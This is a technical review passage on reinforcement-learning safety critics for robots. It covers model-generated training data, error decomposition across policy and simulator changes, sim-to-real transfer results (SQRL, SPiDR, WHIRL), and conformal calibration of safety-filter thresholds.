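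In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared soft actor-critic with MBPO, which adds transitions generated by a learned model to the same algorithm. These can make up 95% of each training batch. The generated data helped in six tasks from the OpenAI Gym test suite. In six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although soft actor-critic learned them. Both suites use the same physics engine. Each generated trajectory had only one step, so errors could not build up within it.

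Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failure to two causes. The model predicted the next state and the reward together, and because their numerical scales differed, training gave the reward too little weight. Predicted rewards stayed close to zero and dominated the critic's training data, so the critic severely underestimated returns. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the model's predictions unreliable. With both problems corrected, the method outperformed soft actor-critic in five of seven tasks it had previously failed. The same correction also fixed these problems in two related methods that filter or penalise uncertain predictions.

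Model training may be even more likely to neglect a cost that is 0 at almost every step. If the predicted costs stayed near zero, a critic trained on them would understate the risk. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to check the cost predictions separately before using model-generated data. The simulation lemma guarantees that cost errors have little effect on the critic only when those errors are small.

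In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and used trajectories of up to 30 steps to compute the critic's targets. Even with this perfect model, final performance rose by at most about 20%, and trajectories longer than five steps brought little further benefit. A model-free method that reuses recorded trajectories did about as well as a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

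They also measured the targets, using 10,000 recorded state-action pairs and simulated returns over 300 steps. Longer trajectories reproduced the distribution of returns better, but the targets' average hardly changed and their variance rose by orders of magnitude. The ordinary critic was therefore already accurate on average, so the model could improve it only a little.

This result may not hold for safety critics. The agents in these experiments observed the full state, so they did not need the memory that a latent state provides. Their continuous control tasks also give rewards often, whereas harm may be rare. Imagined trajectories help a critic more if it has seen few failures, provided the model predicts failures correctly.

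### An experiment that would isolate the model

Researchers could measure the model's effect on a safety critic by freezing one policy, recording its behaviour in a simulator that hides part of the state, and training four critics on the recordings. All four would have the same network size, memory length and number of updates.

| Critic | What trains the encoder | What trains the critic |
|---|---|---|
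| Memory only | The critic's loss | Recorded transitions |
| Learned latent state | The dynamics model's loss | Recorded transitions |
| Imagined data | The dynamics model's loss | Recorded transitions and trajectories from the learned model |
| Perfect data | The dynamics model's loss | Recorded transitions and trajectories from the simulator |

The researchers would then compare each critic's estimates with cost returns measured from new states. Suppose the average absolute errors were 4.0 with memory only, 2.5 with the learned latent state, 3.0 with imagined data added and 1.5 with perfect data added instead. The latent state would have reduced the error by 1.5, and the imagined data would have increased it by 0.5. The dynamics model's errors would explain the increase, because perfect data would have reduced the critic's error by 1.0.

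The researchers should report the direction of the errors as well as their size, and give separate figures for states close to failure. They should also repeat the test with fewer recordings, since imagined data are likely to help most when real data are scarce. They should then train a new policy against each critic and measure the errors again, because a test with a frozen policy cannot show whether a policy would learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

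## Whether the estimates hold for a new policy, task or machine

A critic can pass every test in its simulator and still be wrong in use. The agent may act differently after the step in question, it may reach situations that were rare in training, or the real machine may respond differently from the simulated one. Let $f$ be the critic's estimate for a state and action, $\pi$ the policy whose risk it learned, and $\pi'$ the policy now in use. If $Q$ is the true risk, the total error is

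$$f-Q^{\pi'}_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{f-Q^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{Q^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}-Q^{\pi'}_{\text{sim}}}_{\text{change of policy}}+\underbrace{Q^{\pi'}_{\text{sim}}-Q^{\pi'}_{\text{real}}}_{\text{change of machine}}.$$

A test on new simulator states measures only the approximation error, and only for the kinds of states in the test.

### When the policy changes

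Suppose a car that enters a bend without braking crashes 40% of the time, and one that brakes never crashes. If the driver brakes 90% of the time, the risk of a crash is 4%. For a new driver who brakes only half the time, it is 20%. A critic that is exact for the old driver understates the new driver's risk fivefold, although the car and the road are the same. More data from the old driver would not correct this error.

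The worst safety margin $M$ does not have this problem, because it assumes the best avoiding policy regardless of what the task policy does. A low discount factor also reduces the effect. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 by default in SQRL, so events seven or more steps ahead contribute at most 0.08 to the estimate, and the new policy's later behaviour hardly affects it. But an action that will certainly lead to a fall seven steps later then also counts as safe, because its estimate is below their usual threshold of 0.1.

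SQRL's critic is supposed to estimate risk under the masked policy, which avoids actions with high estimates. In the implementation, the masked policy collects the data, but the next action in the training target comes from the unmasked policy. Srinivasan and colleagues did this because the critic overestimated risk so much early in training that it rejected most safe actions. For the driver in the earlier SQRL example, the average risk of the next action is 0.164 without the mask and 0.028 with it. The estimate for the preceding step would therefore be about six times too high for the masked policy.

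### The coverage bound

Let $p$ be the distribution of states and actions in the training data, $q$ their distribution under the new policy, and $e$ the approximation error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e^2]=\sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\,\frac{q(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\,e(s,a)^2\;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^2],\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{q(s,a)}{p(s,a)}.$$

For continuous states, the sums become integrals and $C$ is the largest density ratio. If the mean squared error on the training data is 0.003 and $C$ is 100, the mean squared error under the new policy can be as high as 0.3, which is an error of about 0.55 in a failure probability. The error reaches this limit if the critic is exact on 99% of the training data and wrong by 0.55 on the other 1%, and the new policy visits only that 1%. If the new policy reaches a state that is missing from the data, $C$ is infinite and there is no bound.

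Optimising a policy tends to raise the ratio because it makes a few actions much more common. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each step and the new one always takes the same action, the ratio is 2 for one step, and the new policy's path over ten steps is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as before. The ratio for the final state is equally large if no other path leads there, and smaller if many do. Optimisation also favours actions whose risk the critic understates, which moves the agent towards errors that were hidden in the training average.

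*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports a similar effect on real robots. A standard algorithm, optimising freely in simulation, produced policies that did well there but much worse on hardware, where they behaved dangerously. Penalising departures from recorded behaviour helped only at the right strength. In one test, a medium penalty raised real-world success from 30% to 60%, while a very strong one preserved the original policy's mistakes. SCORE, the paper's method, keeps the policy within the range of the recorded data and reached 100%. These results do not isolate the effect of the density ratio, because they measure task success and because free optimisation can exploit errors in the simulator as well as gaps in the data.

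### SQRL's assumptions and transfer tests

SQRL carries a critic from an easier task to a harder one, and its safety proof rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | A case that violates it |
|---|---|
| The critic is exact for every state and action in its experience | A network with any remaining training error |
| An action leads to a given failure state either with a probability above the threshold or never | A step with a 1% chance of a fall |
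| The pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later | A faster gait with new leg positions |
| Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state | A car that is too fast to stop before a wall |

An exact critic has a training error of 0, so the coverage bound is 0 for any finite ratio, and the coverage assumption only keeps the ratio finite. If the training error is small but nonzero, the bound depends on the size of the ratio, which the proof does not limit. The proof covers a change in physics only if the critic is also exact for the new physics, and a critic that is exact for one level of friction is not exact for another.

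Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the method after raising the friction under the simulated four-legged robot's feet by 25%. They report that it works with the higher friction too, but the fall rate of about 5% is for the test with a faster walk. Adding friction is probably a mild test, since reducing it would be more dangerous for most gaits.

The critic made the hand too cautious in the cube task, where the required rotation increased from 90 to 135 degrees. It may have rated the larger movements as dangerous because they had usually ended in a drop during pre-training. In the faster walking task, training the critic on recent runs of the current policy led to a higher reward, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to less pessimistic estimates.

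### From simulated rooms to real ones

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested a safety critic on a real four-legged robot in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*. They trained a task policy, a backup policy and a reachability critic on camera images from 500 simulated rooms. They then fixed the weights of both policies and adjusted only how the robot chooses among variants of the task policy, using 1,000 simulated rooms that were more realistic. The backup policy takes over when the critic predicts that the robot will come too close to an obstacle.

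They ran each method three times in each of ten real rooms. In the table, "safe" means that the robot did not collide with anything, and "successful" means that it also reached its target.

| Method | Safe, simulation | Safe, real robot | Successful, simulation | Successful, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability critic | 79.4% | 86.7% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| SQRL critic | 71.3% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
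| No safety critic | 36.7% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 43.3% |

The simulated and real results agree within the sampling error of 30 trials. But the conditions favoured transfer, because the real rooms resembled the simulated ones and the policy only had to choose a forward speed and a turning rate. The two critics differed by six safe trials out of 30, which could be due to chance, especially as trials in the same room are not independent.

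Hsu and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 70.8% for safety and 70.1% for success, with 99% confidence. These bounds apply to new rooms from the same distribution as the 1,000 simulated ones. The real results are consistent with the bounds, but the guarantee does not formally extend to real rooms. Success in simulation also varied with the threshold, and was 67.8% with a required margin of 0.05, 78.6% with 0.10 and 76.2% with 0.15. In one real room, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre, and the robot never reached its target.

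### Varied physics and uncertainty penalties

Engineers often prepare a policy for hardware using domain randomization, which means training it in many copies of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction or mass. This training usually limits the average cost over the copies, so a policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous in one of them. If the cost is 10 in nine copies and 60 in the tenth, the average of 15 meets a limit of 25, but the real machine may resemble the tenth copy.

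As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty where the copies disagree. They prove that the real cost return exceeds the average simulated one by at most a multiple of the distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions. Nobody knows this distance before deployment, so they estimate it from the variance of the next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that $n$ copies predict for the same state and action, added up over the state variables $j$:

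$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}).$$

Suppose four copies predict a car's next speed as 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1. The variance is 0.005, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is a negligible 0.0005. Near the limit of the tyres' grip, the predictions might be 3, 4, 6 and 7, with a variance of 2.5 and a penalty of 0.25. A cost critic trained on $\tilde c$ overstates the cost of such manoeuvres by design.

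As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. Policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. The race car also performed its task better with SPiDR, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the target. The Go1 completed all its trials without a fall. Policies trained with RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed commands in only 12% of trials, but RAMU used its default settings.

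The penalty's main weakness is that all the copies can share the same mistake. If none of them models a loose wheel, they all make the same wrong prediction and the penalty is small. The penalty can still help when the model is incomplete. SPiDR met the limit in a simulated racing test where the training simulator lacked some of the effects in the test environment. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) also found SPiDR safe in every environment of its benchmark, but SPiDR earned less reward than the paper's own method and used a value of $\lambda$ tuned separately for each environment. If this tuning requires data from the real machine, SPiDR loses much of its advantage.

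Disagreement among several critics can serve a similar purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trained an ensemble of critics on a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested them on uneven ground with stronger pushes. The safety filter averages the estimates of the most pessimistic critics. With this filter, the robot fell less often than with a neural barrier function or no filter. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked better than 50 because the longer-horizon critics overfitted to the training terrain and became overcautious elsewhere.

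However, the filter's correction to an action is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the safety estimate with respect to the action, $\sigma$ the disagreement among the critics and $\lambda_s$ a constant. With $\lVert g\rVert=\lambda_s=1$, increasing $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 halves the correction. Disagreement therefore makes the estimate more cautious but the response to it weaker, and engineers would have to check which effect is larger on their machine.

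### Inputs and labels that transfer

A critic does not need every input the task policy needs. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot's safety shield received only lidar readings, while the task policy also relied on an external tracking system. The success rate fell from 77.1% in simulation to 61.1% over 18 real episodes, mainly because of tracking drift and noise in the robot's movements. The robot had no collisions when it used the shield, but collided in 27.8% of episodes without it, at the same success rate. It avoided obstacles even when the tracker reported a wrong position. Eighteen episodes without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 15%, at 95% confidence.

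Training with simulated damage labels can also reduce unsafe behaviour on real robots. *OopsieVerse* (2026) compared robot-arm policies trained with and without these labels on two real tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water, with ten trials per task. Policies trained with the labels behaved unsafely, for example by spilling water onto a laptop, in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for policies trained without them. Task completion was about the same. The policies received object positions instead of images, so the test does not show whether a camera-based critic would transfer equally well.

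A different robot body is a larger change. *CrossSafe* (2026) trains a safety critic for several two-armed robots in simulation. It measures failure by the signed distance between an obstacle and the robot, including any object the robot holds, so the measure has the same meaning for every robot. The permitted actions still depend on each robot's joint speeds, so the critic has to account for those speeds.

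### Learning risk from human takeovers

Training on the real machine removes the mismatch between simulator and machine, but the critic needs examples of real danger. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, get these from an operator who takes control before a failure becomes unavoidable. The operator presses a pedal when the robot is about to leave its workspace or drop an object, and the pedal's state labels each recorded step.

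Their method, WHIRL, trains an intervention-aware world model, a latent dynamics model that also predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will be in control at the next step. Besides maximizing its ordinary reward critic's estimate, the policy learns to increase

$$\hat r-\hat d-0.4\,\hat p-u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the probability that the episode ends, and $u$ the disagreement among five dynamics networks. $\hat p$ does not enter the critic's training target, so bootstrapping cannot spread the operator's habits through the value estimates.

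Yin and colleagues tested WHIRL on a robot arm and a hand with 16 joints. In 20 or 30 trials per task without human help, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, compared with 60% to 83% for a similar method without a world model. In a drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control near the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. Removing only the takeover penalty slowed this decline in the two tasks where they tested it, and removing the whole model slowed it further. These results support using takeover predictions to reduce the operator's work, but do not show how much the predictions contributed to the final success rates.

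The estimate $\hat p$ reflects how often the operator takes over, which can differ from the probability of failure. A nervous operator may take over in half of all cases where the true risk is 5%, and the pedal also labels the last, safe part of a recovery as a takeover. The labels also depend on the policy, because an operator intervenes less as the robot improves. Yin and colleagues used one operator and one training run per method and task, and they acknowledge that a more or less cautious operator may require recalibration. Their trials varied object positions but included no new objects.

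### Continued training on the real machine

In principle, continued training corrects all three parts of the error, because the data come from the current policy on the real machine. But the policy may change before the critic has adapted. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) examined this in over 100 training runs on a robot arm, a walking robot and a race car. Training only on new data, or updating the policy and the critic together from the start, could make learning unstable. Keeping earlier data and delaying the policy's updates led to steady improvement. The experiments concern general reinforcement learning, but the same delay should help a cost critic, because its errors also affect the policy.

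Another option is to limit how much the policy can change. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a policy on a real four-legged robot by adding a rank-1 correction, the product of two vectors, to the network's weight matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. Combined with explicit safety constraints, the method reduced fine-tuning time by 46.5% compared with standard PPO and nearly eliminated safety violations. A small correction probably also keeps the density ratio low, but it would not be enough for a task that requires very different movements.

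### Recalibrating the threshold

Changing a filter's threshold takes less work than retraining its critic, but it corrects only some errors. *AnySafe* proves that subtracting a constant from every safety margin lowers the exact reachability value by the same constant, so engineers can adjust the threshold afterwards instead of solving for the value again. With a learned value, this adjustment works only if the error is similar everywhere. If the critic rates a dangerous action as safer than a harmless one, every threshold that blocks the dangerous action also blocks the harmless one.

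Calibrating a filter also changes which states the machine visits. For example, a stricter filter chosen using runs recorded with a lenient one will intervene earlier. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that this change can invalidate conformal calibration, which requires the new states to resemble the recorded ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, concludes that a guarantee for whole episodes needs a fixed filter, and that changing the filter requires either fresh calibration or a separate bound on the effect of the change.

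*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold for switching to a backup controller during operation. After each step, it compares the critic's earlier safety value with the value after the new observation, and becomes more cautious if the predictions have been unreliable. It achieved higher safety values than fixed thresholds without switching to the backup controller excessively. But its guarantee only limits how often the machine takes actions that the critic rates as unsafe, so the machine can satisfy the guarantee and still fail if the critic consistently rates a real danger as safe.

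The most reliable check is to fix the policy, critic and threshold, then test the complete system on the real machine. Engineers need about 300 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They must repeat the test if they change the policy, critic or threshold.
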